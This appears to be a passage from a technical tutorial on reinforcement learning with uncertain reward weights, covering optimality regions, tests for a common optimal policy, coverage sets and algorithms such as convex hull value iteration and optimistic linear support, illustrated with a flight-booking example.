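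Some optimality regions contain whole lines. This always happens in a discounted problem where every state-action pair has its own weight. Suppose we choose any number h(s) for each state and add γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to the reward for each action, where s′ is the next state. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for −h at the starting state, which no policy can influence. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, however large the numbers are. A weight set can therefore be very wide in these directions and still need only one policy. Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and colleagues with the first use of such "potential functions". They study algorithms that keep adjusting the reward, without changing which policies are optimal, until taking the action with the highest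 immediate reward is optimal.

### Zero weights

When w = 0, every policy earns zero reward, so every policy is optimal and the zero vector belongs to every optimality region. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and a zero reward fits any behaviour. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) call the zero reward degenerate for this reason in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

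A corner at zero doesn't affect whether a common optimal policy exists, but zero in the middle of the weight set does. Suppose a designer knows only that each weight is between −1 and 1, and so doesn't know its sign. For every w in the weight set, −w is then also in the set. A policy that is optimal at both w and −w has the highest return at w and also the lowest, so all policies tie at w. This holds for every w in the set, so a common optimal policy exists only if all policies have the same feature expectations.

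### Checking one state at a time

An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies. Comparing π with each of them is wasteful, because it is enough to check single changes of action. Let μ(s, π) be the feature expectations of following π from state s. Let μ(s, b, π) be the feature expectations of taking action b in state s and following π afterwards:

μ(s, b, π) = φ(s, b) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b) μ(s′, π).

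Write d(s, b) for the difference μ(s, π) − μ(s, b, π). Then π is optimal from every starting state under the weights w if and only if

w·d(s, b) ≥ 0 for every state s and action b.

For a deterministic policy, the inequality for the policy's own action is 0 ≥ 0. That leaves |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities, or 30 in the example above.

If w·d(s, b) is negative, an agent in state s does better by taking b once and then returning to π, so π is not optimal from s. Conversely, suppose all the inequalities hold, and let the agent follow another policy π′ for n steps before switching to π. Delaying the switch by one step replaces one action of π with one of π′, which cannot raise the return. So for every n, the agent's return is at most the return from following π from the start. As n grows, discounting shrinks the contribution of the steps after the switch to zero, and the agent's return approaches that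 of π′. Therefore the return of π′ is no higher than that of π.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the set of weights under which a policy is optimal its "behavioral equivalence class". They credit the state-by-state description to Ng and Russell, who published it in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the state. With one reward per state, collected in a vector R, it takes the form

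(T_π − T_b)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action b.

T_π and T_b are the tables of transition probabilities under π and when b is always used. The product (I − γT_π)⁻¹R lists the value of π from each state. Multiplying it by the first factor compares the expected value of the next state under π and under b. The reward in the current state cancels because it is the same for both.

Brown and Niekum work through a grid with two rows of three cells. The top left cell ends the run, the top middle cell is grey and the rest are white. An agent can move up, down, left or right, and γ = 0.9. Let w₀ be the reward for a white cell and w₁ the reward for a grey one. From the top right cell, the policy goes down and around the grey cell instead of straight through it. Going around is at least as good when

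w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀.

This simplifies to (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ ≥ w₁, or 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. There are 24 inequalities, one for each cell and direction, but this one and w₀ ≤ 0 are enough to define the region. If w₀ were positive, an optimal agent would wander among white cells and never finish. When w₀ is negative, the detour is worthwhile if the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. The policy is therefore optimal for every mixture of (−1, −3) and (−1, −5), but not for (−1, −2).

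The other inequalities are redundant, meaning that the ones that are kept imply them. To test an inequality, Brown and Niekum remove it and use a linear program to check whether those left still imply it. If they do, it is discarded, and each inequality needs to be tested only once.

If two actions in a state must both be optimal, the weights have to satisfy an inequality in each direction, which amounts to an equation. The region of weights is then flat, so it has no volume even though it may still contain a wide range of weights. Brown and Niekum found that this caused errors in an earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, which chose demonstrations for a learner by estimating the volume of the remaining weights through random sampling. After a demonstration of two tied actions in one state, the algorithm estimated that no uncertainty remained. Brown and Niekum's method works with the inequalities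 directly and is also faster. In tests on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, it took about one second on average, against nearly three hours for sampling with ten million points.

Komanduru and Honorio use the same inequalities to ask whether any reward makes a given policy optimal. They treat the differences as points and distinguish three cases. If the origin is outside the convex hull of the points, some reward satisfies every inequality strictly. If the origin is on the boundary, some non-zero reward satisfies them all, but at least one always holds with equality. If the origin is in the interior, only the zero reward works. This last case cannot occur as stated, because their rewards depend only on the state, and a reward that is the same in every state makes all policies tie. The points therefore all lie in a plane perpendicular to that constant reward, and their hull has no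 interior. The classification makes sense if constant rewards are excluded.

### Optimal from the start, or in every state

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, a policy is optimal if it has the highest expected return from the start distribution. Baroncini and colleagues require it to have the highest return from every state, which is stricter because it also applies to states the policy never reaches.

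Suppose flights A, C and D have sold out. Alice can either book B or take flight E to a hub airport and choose between flights F and G there. E costs $1 and takes 2 hours.

| Route | Price | Hours | Cost at p = 0.45 | Cost at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B from home | $2 | 5 | 3.65 | 2.75 |
| E then F from home | $5 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| E then G from home | $2 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| F from the hub | $4 | 1 | 2.35 | 3.25 |
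| G from the hub | $1 | 6 | 3.75 | 2.25 |

From home, B is best at both ends of the range, so it is best throughout. But a complete policy also needs a choice at the hub, where F is best at p = 0.45 and G is best at p = 0.75, so no single policy is optimal from both places over the whole range. This doesn't matter if Alice always starts at home, but it does if a storm might divert her to the hub.

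Two policies book B at home, but one books F at the hub and the other books G. Starting from home, neither reaches the hub, so they have the same feature expectations and the same optimality region. But the policy that books F is optimal in every state for p from 0.4 to 0.625, and the one that books G is optimal in every state for p from 0.625 to 1.

Dropping the inequality at the hub is not enough to test optimality from home only, because the inequality at home assumes that Alice would follow the same policy at the hub. Take the policy that books B and G, at p = 0.2. The inequality at home compares B, which costs 4.4, with E then G, which costs 6.8, so B appears optimal even though E then F costs only 3.4. The inequality leaves out E then F because the policy wrongly chooses G at the hub.

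The two kinds of optimality coincide when the start distribution gives every state a positive probability. A policy's expected regret is then an average, with positive weights, of its regrets from the individual states, so it is zero only if the regret from every state is zero. A designer who wants optimality in every state can therefore spread the start distribution over all the states and then test expected return.

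Equal feature expectations guarantee equal returns only if the features include everything that affects the reward. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* gives an example with five cells in a row and rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell. The optimal policy heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, while its mirror image heads left and alternates between the first two. A learner that counts only visits to the middle cell gets the same total for both policies, although the true return of one is the negative of the other.

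### When the corners are listed

Suppose the designer has a list of corners c₁, …, cₘ. The first step is to solve the decision problem at each corner, which gives the optimal values V*(c₁), …, V*(cₘ). A single linear program can then search for a policy that achieves all of them. Its unknowns are the visit frequencies η(s, a), which must be non-negative, obey the conservation law for visits and satisfy

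cᵢ·Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a)φ(s, a) ≥ V*(cᵢ) for every corner cᵢ.

Any solution to the linear program is the occupancy measure of some policy, and the inequalities ensure that this policy earns the optimal value at every corner. A common optimal policy therefore exists exactly when the program has a solution. With 100 states, 4 actions and 8 corners, the procedure requires solving eight decision problems and one linear program with 400 non-negative unknowns and 108 other constraints.

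In Alice's two-state problem, let x(B), x(E), x(F) and x(G) be the probabilities that she takes each flight. She starts at home, so x(B) + x(E) = 1 and x(F) + x(G) = x(E). Taking these into account, her expected cost exceeds the optimum by

0.25x(F) + 1.65x(G) at p = 0.45,
1.75x(F) + 0.75x(G) at p = 0.75.

Neither excess can be positive, so x(F) and x(G) are both zero and Alice books B.

To test optimality in every state, let her start at home or at the hub with probability ½ each. The conservation equations become x(B) + x(E) = ½ and x(F) + x(G) = ½ + x(E), and the excess costs become

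0.25x(E) + 1.4x(G) at p = 0.45,
0.75x(E) + x(F) at p = 0.75.

The first must be zero, so x(G) = 0. The second must be zero, so x(F) = 0. But x(F) + x(G) is at least ½, so the program has no solution.

Rounding errors can make a program like this infeasible even when a common optimal policy exists. The usual remedy is to replace V*(cᵢ) with V*(cᵢ) − t at every corner and find the smallest t that makes the program feasible. If the smallest t is zero, a common optimal policy exists. Otherwise, the program returns a policy whose regret is at most t at every corner, and therefore throughout the set. The test at a single weighting takes as many solves, but it bounds the regret at a corner less tightly when that corner has a small share in the mixture.

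### When inequalities define the set

Listing corners becomes impractical when W is a box with many uncertain weights. With 30 of them, it has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion. The designer can work with the inequalities that define W instead:

1. Choose a weight vector w₀ in the relative interior of W, which is W without its rim. For a segment, this means any point except the two ends. For a box, the centre will do.
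2. Solve the decision problem at w₀ for a policy π that is optimal in every state. Value iteration does this, as does any solver that maximises expected return from a start distribution covering all the states.
3. Compute μ(s, π) for every state, and from these the differences d(s, b).
4. For each state s and each action b that π does not take there, find the smallest value of w·d(s, b) over W.

If none of these smallest values is negative, π is optimal in every state for every weight vector in W. If any of them is negative, no policy is.

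Step 3 takes little computation. The feature expectations satisfy the same kind of linear equations as values do, with one system for each feature, and Brown and Niekum point out that evaluating a policy takes much less computation than finding an optimal one. Step 4 requires solving |S|(|A| − 1) linear programs with only k unknowns each, so 100 states and 4 actions give 300 programs. If the weight set is a box, these programs don't need a solver. To minimise w·d(s, b), set each weight to the bottom of its interval if the matching entry of d(s, b) is positive, and to the top if it is negative.

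Several policies may be optimal at w₀, and the solver may return any of them. This does no harm. Suppose some policy π* is optimal in every state throughout W, and let w be any weight vector in W. Because w₀ is in the relative interior, we can move slightly past w₀ in the direction away from w and still be in W. So for some small ε > 0, W contains

w⁻ = w₀ + ε(w₀ − w).

Rearranging shows that w₀ is a mixture of w and w⁻, with weights ε/(1 + ε) and 1/(1 + ε). Both weights are positive and π* is optimal at both w and w⁻, so the earlier result about strictly positive mixtures applies from every starting state. Since π is optimal at w₀, it is also optimal at w. If a common optimal policy exists, any policy the solver returns at w₀ is therefore one, and finding it does not require listing the corners.

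For Alice's range from 0.45 to 0.75, take p = 0.6. From home, B costs 3.2 and the cheapest route through the hub costs 4.2. At the hub, F costs 2.8 and G costs 3. The optimal policy is therefore B at home and F at the hub, which leaves two inequalities to check:

- **Home:** E then F costs 5p − 2 more than B. The smallest value in the range is 0.25, at p = 0.45.
- **Hub:** G costs 5 − 8p more than F. The smallest value in the range is −1, at p = 0.75.

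The second is negative, so no policy is optimal in both states throughout the range. If the range ended at 0.6, the smallest value at the hub would be 0.2, and the policy would pass the test.

For a designer who cares only about returns from the start distribution, if the inequality fails in a state that π reaches from the start, no policy is optimal from the start throughout W. A failure only in states that π never reaches doesn't settle whether such a policy exists. Here the inequality fails at the hub, yet the linear program over visits has already shown that B is optimal from home throughout W. When π reaches every state, the two kinds of optimality agree and the test is exact for both.

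The small linear programs in step 4 work because π is fixed in every state, so each inequality is linear in w. Testing optimality only from the start would mean letting the policy's choices in unvisited states change with the weights. The search would then be over both weights and choices, and the objective would multiply the two together, which a linear program cannot handle directly.

### Testing an agent's own weights

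Optimality regions can also show whether an agent that optimises its own weights will behave as a person wants. In 2021, Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and two colleagues developed a procedure for this called value alignment verification. According to Panigrahi and Patnaik, in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, it is meant to test a robot's behaviour against human expectations with as few questions as possible. The original experiments used a wide range of grid worlds and a simulated driving task with continuous states.

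In the simplest case, the person's weights w* are known and the robot acts optimally for its own weights w′. The tester finds a policy that is optimal for w*, works out that policy's optimality region, and checks whether w′ lies inside. The two weight vectors don't have to match for the robot to pass. In the six-cell grid, going around the grey cell is optimal for both a person with weights (−1, −3) and a robot with weights (−1, −5). A robot with weights (−1, −2) would go straight through the grey cell and fail the test.

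The number of questions depends on what the robot can report. If it can state its weights, one question is enough. If it can only give the reward for individual states, the rewards for k states with linearly independent features determine all k weights. If it can only compare two routes, the tester needs one comparison for each non-redundant inequality, provided that suitable pairs of routes exist. The six-cell grid needs two comparisons, one between the detour and the short cut, and one between finishing and lingering on white cells. Under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can provably verify alignment across infinitely many environments.

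A robot whose weights are on the boundary of the region can cause a loss, because it may break ties differently from the person. Brown and Niekum had claimed that any weights in the region cause no loss, provided that the reward isn't the same in every state, but the flights are a counterexample. Suppose Alice's true weight on price is 0.5, so B is best for her, with a cost of 3.5. A robot with p = 0.8 is in B's region but is indifferent between A and B. Brown and Niekum assume that an agent chooses with equal probability among optimal actions, so this robot would book A half the time. Alice's cost for A is 5, so her expected loss is 0.75. The test is safe if the robot's weights satisfy a strict inequality for every action that is not optimal for the person. This problem doesn't arise when a designer looks for a common optimal policy, because the designer can choose how the agent breaks ties.

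Panigrahi and Patnaik repeated the grid-world experiments for a reproducibility challenge, adding a larger set of actions and testing rewards that depend non-linearly on the features. *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* reports high accuracy with few false positives or false negatives, which supports the original claims. These results are encouraging, but they come from small simulated worlds where a tester can compute the optimality region exactly. The exact test also assumes that the robot acts optimally for its weights and answers questions about them truthfully.

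### Estimated features and imperfect policies

In larger problems, the designer usually has to estimate feature expectations from simulated or recorded runs. If every entry of the estimated d(s, b) is within ε of its true value, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, then the estimate of w·d(s, b) is off by at most ε. If the smallest estimate over W is at least ε, the true inequality w·d(s, b) ≥ 0 holds throughout W. If the smallest estimate is below −ε, the inequality fails for some w in W, and if it is in between, the test is inconclusive.

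For weights from 0.45 to 0.75, flight B's smallest lead is 0.15, over flight C at 0.45. If each price and duration is off by at most 0.07, the leads are off by at most 0.14, so B is certain to be optimal throughout the range. For weights from 3/7 to 0.8, B ties with another flight at each end, so even a tiny error in a price or duration can make the other flight better there.

Komanduru and Honorio prove a related result for inferring a reward when the transition probabilities are estimated. They assume that some reward, with entries whose absolute values sum to 1, satisfies every inequality with a margin of at least β. If the estimated differences are within β/2 of the true ones, the reward their method finds also makes the policy optimal in the true environment. The error limit is half the margin because the errors matter twice, once in choosing the reward and again in applying it. When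 the margin is zero, no finite number of samples is enough.

Their bound on the number of samples is very conservative. It assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state in one step with a probability of at least α. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the bound requires about 430 billion samples to guarantee success with 95% probability. Much of this comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 here. The bound shows that enough samples will settle any case with a positive margin, but it is of little use for planning an experiment.

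Imperfect training affects the two tests differently. When the corners are listed, it can produce a false positive. For example, if p ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, D is best at the lower end and C at the upper end. If the solver misses D and returns C at p = 0.1, C appears to be optimal at both corners, although its regret at p = 0.1 is 0.6. An upper bound on the optimal value at each corner guards against this error. Any numbers v(s) that satisfy v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action give such a bound, because no policy can then earn more than v(s) from s.

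A positive result from the test at an interior point still approximately holds when training is imperfect. Suppose π is the trained policy and w·d(s, b) is at least −ε for every state s, action b and weight vector w in W. Each departure from π then gains at most ε, and these gains total at most ε/(1 − γ) after discounting. So π has regret of at most ε/(1 − γ) from every state and for every w in W, whether or not it was optimal at w₀. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 10ε.

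A negative result is less reliable because the trained policy π may fail where a better one would have passed, but a limit on π's regret at w₀ can rule this out. Suppose W is a box centred at w₀, and π has regret of at most δ from every state at w₀. Each w in the box has a mirror image in the box, with w₀ halfway between them. If one policy were optimal throughout the box, its lead over π at w₀ would be the average of its leads at w and the mirror image. That average is at most δ and neither lead is negative, so the lead at w would be at most 2δ. An inequality that fails by more than 2δ therefore proves that no policy is optimal in every state throughout the box.

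More data and better training cannot make up for missing features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* considers a learner that sees only some of the features, or only some combinations of them, and matches a teacher's totals for these to within ε. The paper's bound on the difference between their true returns has two terms. The first is proportional to ε, so it shrinks as the imitation improves. The second depends on how strongly the true reward weights features the learner cannot see, and stays the same even if the learner matches the visible totals exactly.

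## When a set of weights needs several policies

If Alice's weight on price can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, no single flight is best throughout the range. The best flight changes three times as p rises:

| Weight on price, p | Best flight | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.25 | D | 1 + 8p |
| 0.25 to 3/7 | C | 2 + 4p |
| 3/7 to 0.8 | B | 5 − 3p |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | A | 9 − 8p |

Two flights tie for best at each of the breakpoints, p = 0.25, 3/7 and 0.8, and the graph of the lowest cost bends there. Each flight's line also shows its features, since its height is the flight's hours at p = 0 and its price at p = 1. Similarly, for any number of features, wherever all optimal policies have the same feature expectations, the gradient of V* is the vector of those expectations. V* therefore bends only where the optimal feature expectations change.

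Solving the problem at the two corners finds only D and A. It misses B and C, which together are best over more than two-thirds of the range. Suppose Alice considers only D and A and picks the better one once she knows her true weight. At p = 0.5 both cost 5, while B costs 3.5, so she can lose as much as 1.5 by ignoring the other flights.

### Policies that the corners miss

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) describes guinea pigs that each run through a maze to one of four stashes of food. The features are the amounts of hay and carrot, which are (1, 0) at location 1, (0, 1) at location 2, (0.6, 0.6) at location 3 and (0.7, 0.4) at location 4. Chester likes only hay, so he should go to location 1. Milo likes only carrot, so he should go to location 2. Louis likes both equally and does best at location 3.

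With a weight of w on hay and 1 − w on carrot, location 1 is worth w and location 2 is worth 1 − w. Location 3 is worth 0.6 whatever w is, so it is the best choice for w from 0.4 to 0.6, although it is not optimal for Chester or Milo. Tossing a coin between their two choices is worth only 0.5 to Louis, less than the 0.6 he gets from location 3. Location 4 is worth 0.4 + 0.3w, which is always less than the best of the other three, so it is not optimal for any guinea pig.

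A policy that is best in the middle can also lack something that the corner policies share, as in the three-way choice from Krasheninnikov and colleagues. With the illustrative features used earlier, (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8, 0), the third option is best for every mixture of the weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in which the first has a share between 0.2 and 0.8. Adding the two rewards, a common way to combine them, has the same effect as averaging them.

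The agent gives up the third feature because its weight is zero in both weight vectors. If its weight were at least 0.3 in both, each of the first two options would score at least 0.8 at the midpoint, and the third option would never score higher than both of them.

The choice of weight set also affects which policies the agent needs. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' small grid world, a robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. One source gives a weight of 3 to cake and 1 to pasta, and the other gives 3 to toast and 1 to pasta. Everywhere on the segment between these weightings, cake or toast has a weight of at least 1.5, so the robot never makes pasta. But if errors can affect each weight separately, the weight set is a box, and one of its corners gives no weight to cake or toast. Pasta is the best choice at that corner, so the robot also needs a policy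 that makes pasta.

### Four notions of optimality

A policy can be a sensible choice in several different senses:

| Notion | What it requires of a policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for all of W | It is optimal at every weight vector in W. | Flight B, for p from 0.45 to 0.75 |
| Optimal for some of W | It is optimal at one or more weight vectors in W. | Flight B, for p from 0.1 to 0.9 |
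| Unbeaten across W | No single policy is at least as good everywhere in W and better somewhere in W. | (1, 1) in a choice among (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), for all non-negative weights |
| Pareto optimal | No single policy is at least as good on every feature and better on one or more. | Flight A, whatever W is |

The top two rows have names in research on linear programs with uncertain weights. Gao and Inuiguchi call a solution "necessarily optimal" if it is optimal for every weighting in W. Inuiguchi, Higashitani and Tanino, in a 2000 paper on listing such solutions, use "possibly optimal" for a solution that is optimal for at least one weighting in W.

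The example in the third row has three options with returns of (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on two objectives. With weights w and 1 − w, they are worth 3w, 1 and 2 − 2w. The middle option beats (3, 0) when w is below 1/3 and beats (0, 2) when w is above 1/2, so it is not optimal for any w. It comes closest at w = 0.4, where the other two are each worth 1.2. But neither of them beats the middle option for every w, because (3, 0) is worse on the second objective and (0, 2) is worse on the first.

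Pareto optimality depends only on the features, so a Pareto optimal policy can be a poor choice for every weight vector in W. Flight A is Pareto optimal because it is the cheapest, but B is better for every p from 0.45 to 0.75. When all the weights in W are positive, an unbeaten policy is Pareto optimal, because a policy that is worse than another on some feature and better on none would score lower than it for every weight vector in W.

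A tie can make a policy possibly optimal even though another policy is at least as good across the whole set. For p from 0.8 to 0.9, flight B is optimal only at p = 0.8, where it ties with flight A. Flight A is better everywhere else in the range, so Alice has no reason to keep B.

(1, 1) and the guinea pig's location 4 are Pareto optimal only if the agent cannot randomise. Choosing (3, 0) with probability 0.4 and (0, 2) otherwise gives an expected (1.2, 1.2), which is better than (1, 1) on both objectives. Going to location 1 with probability 0.25 and to location 3 otherwise gives an expected (0.7, 0.45), which is as much hay as location 4 and more carrot.

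If randomised policies are allowed, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is optimal under some weighting that gives every feature a positive weight. Likewise, it is unbeaten across W exactly when it is optimal at some strictly positive mixture of the corners. Li and colleagues claim the result about Pareto optimality for any set of points, but the bare set of three options above is a counterexample. They wrongly assume in their proof that a Pareto-optimal point is at least as good as every other point on every objective. The result does hold for a polytope, which is the case they need.

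### How many policies a set can need

A coverage set contains an optimal policy for every weight vector in W. A common optimal policy forms a coverage set by itself. For p from 0.1 to 0.9, the smallest coverage set has four members, because each flight is the only optimal one for some p in that range.

A coverage set doesn't have to contain every possibly optimal policy. Suppose the airline added a flight that costs $4 and takes 3.5 hours. These features are halfway between those of B and C, so the new flight would be optimal only at p = 3/7, in a tie with both. Alice could ignore it without losing anything.

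The number of policies needed is at most the number of deterministic policies, |A|^|S|. Barrett and Narayanan give this as the worst case, and it can occur when every state-action pair has its own weight. If the reward is 1 for the actions a deterministic policy chooses and 0 for all others, that policy earns 1/(1 − γ) in a discounted problem, and any policy that differs from it in a state the agent might visit earns less. If the agent can start in any state, every deterministic policy is therefore the unique optimum for some reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, a coverage set for all rewards must contain all 1,048,576 deterministic policies.

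With only two features, the number is often far smaller. Suppose Alice has to book 10 separate trips, choosing a cheap flight or a quick one for each. She has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to book them. On each trip, the quick flight is worth its extra cost when p is below some threshold. If the 10 thresholds differ, she changes one booking at a time as p rises from 0 to 1, so 11 policies are enough.

The number of policies needed can grow much faster when the choices affect each other, as in finding a route through a road network. Suppose the network has n junctions and at most one road in each direction between any two of them. Each road has a toll and a driving time, and the traveller minimises p × toll + (1 − p) × time. The best route between two junctions that uses at most 2m roads consists of a route to some halfway junction and a route onwards, each with at most m roads. If the lowest cost between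 any two junctions using at most m roads has at most N linear pieces as p varies, the sum of two such costs has at most 2N − 1 pieces. Taking the lowest cost over all n possible halfway junctions leaves at most n(2N − 1) pieces, because each straight line can be lowest on only one interval.

Doubling the permitted number of roads therefore multiplies the limit by less than 2n. With one road permitted, the lowest cost has one piece, and log₂ n doublings allow routes of n roads, so the lowest cost has at most (2n)^(log₂ n) pieces when n is a power of 2. For 16 junctions, this limit is about a million, although two junctions can be joined by about 237 billion routes that don't repeat a junction. The limit still grows faster than any polynomial in n, and Patricia Carstensen showed in 1983 that the number of breakpoints does too for some families of networks. A weight set with two corners can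 therefore need a very large number of policies.

Published examples tend to need few policies, though they are also small. Barrett and Narayanan tested a problem like those in strategy games, in which an agent leaves its base to collect two resources from a grid. Entering either of two enemy squares carries a 10% risk of an attack, which sends the agent back to base without its cargo. The three features are attacks suffered and units of each resource brought home. For non-negative weights on the resources and on avoiding attacks, six policies are enough:

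- go directly to resource 2 and avoid both enemies
- collect both resources and pass through both enemy squares
- collect both resources, avoiding enemy 1 but passing through enemy 2
- collect resource 1 and pass through enemy 1 in both directions
- collect resource 1 and pass through enemy 1 only once
- collect resource 1 and avoid both enemies.

The weights form a triangle once their scale is fixed. A solver that returned one policy for each corner of the triangle would miss at least half of the policies in this list.

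### Convex hull value iteration

Barrett and Narayanan found these six policies with an algorithm called convex hull value iteration. Instead of one estimated return for each state and action, it stores a set of feature vectors, so that it can find the best return for any weights. To update the set for action a in state s, it does the following:

1. For each possible next state, pool the vectors stored for all the actions there.
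2. Keep only the vertices of the pool's convex hull. For any weights, at least one of these vertices is as good as anything else in the pool.
3. Combine the next states. Each way of picking one vector per next state gives an average, weighted by the probabilities of reaching those states. Discard the averages that are not vertices of their convex hull.
4. Multiply the remaining vectors by γ and add φ(s, a) to each.

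The algorithm repeats these updates for every state and action until the sets converge. For any fixed w, the best average uses the best vector for each next state separately, so each update does what ordinary value iteration would do for w, but for all weights at once.

In Alice's two-state problem, the algorithm keeps both flights from the hub, F with features (4, 1) and G with (1, 6). Taking E adds $1 and 2 hours, so the pool at home contains (5, 3), (2, 8) and B's (2, 5). If Alice dislikes both spending and travelling, she can discard (2, 8), because B costs the same and is quicker. That leaves B and the route through E and F, which tie at p = 0.4.

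Two policies are therefore enough for all p from 0 to 1 if Alice always starts at home. If she might also start at the hub, she needs three: one that books E and F, for p below 0.4, and the two that book B at home but differ at the hub.

The drawback is that handling the sets can be slow. With n vectors in each set and k features, Barrett and Narayanan estimate that an update can take about n to the power 2⌊k/2⌋ times as long as in ordinary value iteration, where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. They expect this to be manageable with five or fewer features. But with four features and 50 vectors in each set, an update could already take about 50⁴, or 6.25 million, times as long, so the method is practical only when the sets stay small or the worst case doesn't arise.

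Barrett and Narayanan suggest two ways to save time. If the sign of every weight is known, the algorithm needs only part of each hull, which reduces the hull computation by a factor of 2ᵏ on average. It can also store a reason for keeping or discarding each vector, and check whether those reasons still hold before rebuilding the hull.

### Optimistic linear support

Another approach is to solve ordinary decision problems at a few well-chosen weight vectors. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, extend an existing algorithm of this kind. At any stage, the agent has some stored policies, and the best return among them is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights. The algorithm looks for missing policies at the kinks, the points where the linear pieces of this function meet:

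1. Put the corners of the weight set in a queue.
2. Take the most promising weight vector from the queue, solve the decision problem there and calculate the feature expectations of the resulting policy.
3. If these are new, store the policy, remove any queued points where it beats all the earlier ones, and add the new kinks to the queue.
4. Rank each new kink by how much an undiscovered policy could improve on the stored ones there. A linear program gives an upper limit, using the fact that no policy can exceed the optimal value at any weight vector already solved.
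5. Return to step 2 unless the queue is empty.

Alegre and colleagues call the kinks "corner weights", although most of them are not corners of the weight set. Checking the kinks is enough because V* is convex. On each piece where the best stored return is linear, V* minus that return is also convex, so it is largest at a vertex of the piece. If the stored policies can't be improved on at any kink, they can't be improved on at any other weight vector.

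For the flights, the algorithm starts at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 and finds D and A, each with a cost of 1.8. Their lines cross at p = 0.5, where both cost 5. Since no policy can cost less than 1.8 at either end, none can cost less than 1.8 at p = 0.5, so another policy could save at most 3.2 there. Solving the problem at p = 0.5 gives B, which costs 3.5.

B's line crosses D's at p = 4/11, or about 0.36, and A's at p = 0.8. The possible improvements at these points are about 0.99 and 0.375, so the algorithm tries 4/11 next and finds C. C's line crosses D's at p = 0.25 and B's at p = 3/7. The algorithm solves the problem at 0.25, 3/7 and 0.8, finds no better policy, and stops.

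The algorithm solves seven problems to find four policies and confirm three breakpoints. In general, Alegre and colleagues give a limit on the number of problems, proportional to the number of policies in the coverage set plus the number of kinks. An agent that can tolerate a loss of 0.375 can stop after the fourth solve, because no remaining point offers a larger saving.

In the extension by Alegre and colleagues, the agent also stores each policy's successor features, which are the expected totals μ(s, b, π) from the state-by-state test. Given a new weight vector, the agent can calculate the value of every action under every stored policy and take the action with the highest value. This rule, called generalized policy improvement, does at least as well as the best stored policy.

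It can also do better. Suppose the only stored policy books B at home and F at the hub, and Alice's true weight is p = 0.2. Following the stored policy from home costs 4.4. The agent calculates from the policy's successor features that taking E first and then following the policy costs 3.4, so it takes E and then F. The agent can therefore get two of the three policies Alice needs from one stored policy.

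This rule is optimal for every weight vector in W if the coverage set is complete. Otherwise, its loss at w is at most the product of 2/(1 − γ), the length of the longest feature vector, and the distance from w to the nearest weight vector the agent has already solved. Since 2/(1 − γ) is 20 when γ = 0.9, the bound is useful only when that distance is small.

Alegre and colleagues tested the method on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. After learning three policies, the agent could combine them to reproduce the whole coverage set. On a simulated robot arm with four targets, the method reached its best performance after five policies, and the other methods had not matched it after three times as many. In a grid of four rooms, one of these other methods, which always trains on the weights where the stored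 policies do worst, was ahead for the first five policies but then stopped improving. The robot arm experiment used neural networks, which seldom find exactly optimal policies. If each solution is within ε of optimal, the algorithm guarantees only that the final set is within ε of optimal.

Alegre and colleagues assume that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They say this loses no generality because rescaling a reward doesn't change its optimal policies, but rescaling can't change the sign of a weight. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can instead start the queue with the corners of the actual weight set.

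### Moving between neighbouring policies

Another way to build a coverage set is to move from one optimality region to the next. A region ends where one of the inequalities w·d(s, b) ≥ 0 becomes an equality. At that boundary, action b ties with the policy's action in state s, and beyond it b is better. If no other actions tie there, the optimal policy on the other side differs only in taking b in s.

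For a segment of weights, one can solve the problem at one end, move along the segment until the first inequality becomes an equality, change that action and repeat. Alice starts with D at p = 0.1. The other flights tie with D at 0.25 (C), 4/11 (B) and 0.5 (A), so she switches to C at 0.25. She then switches to B at 3/7, where it ties with C, and to A at 0.8, where it ties with B. She finds all four flights after solving only one decision problem.

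Li and colleagues developed a search of this kind for any number of objectives. They look for the whole Pareto front, which is the set of all Pareto-optimal totals, including those of randomised policies:

1. Solve the problem for one weighting in which every weight is positive, and put the resulting policy in a queue.
2. Take a policy from the queue and evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from it in exactly one state. Discard those that are worse than another on some objective and better on none.
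3. Compute the convex hull of the remaining totals and those of the current policy. Of the edges and larger faces that meet at the current policy, keep those that are optimal for some weighting in which every weight is positive.
4. Add any new policies at the vertices of these faces to the queue, and return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

The search starts from flight B and keeps the edges to A and C. From C it finds D. It rejects the edge between A and D because that edge is not optimal for any positive weighting.

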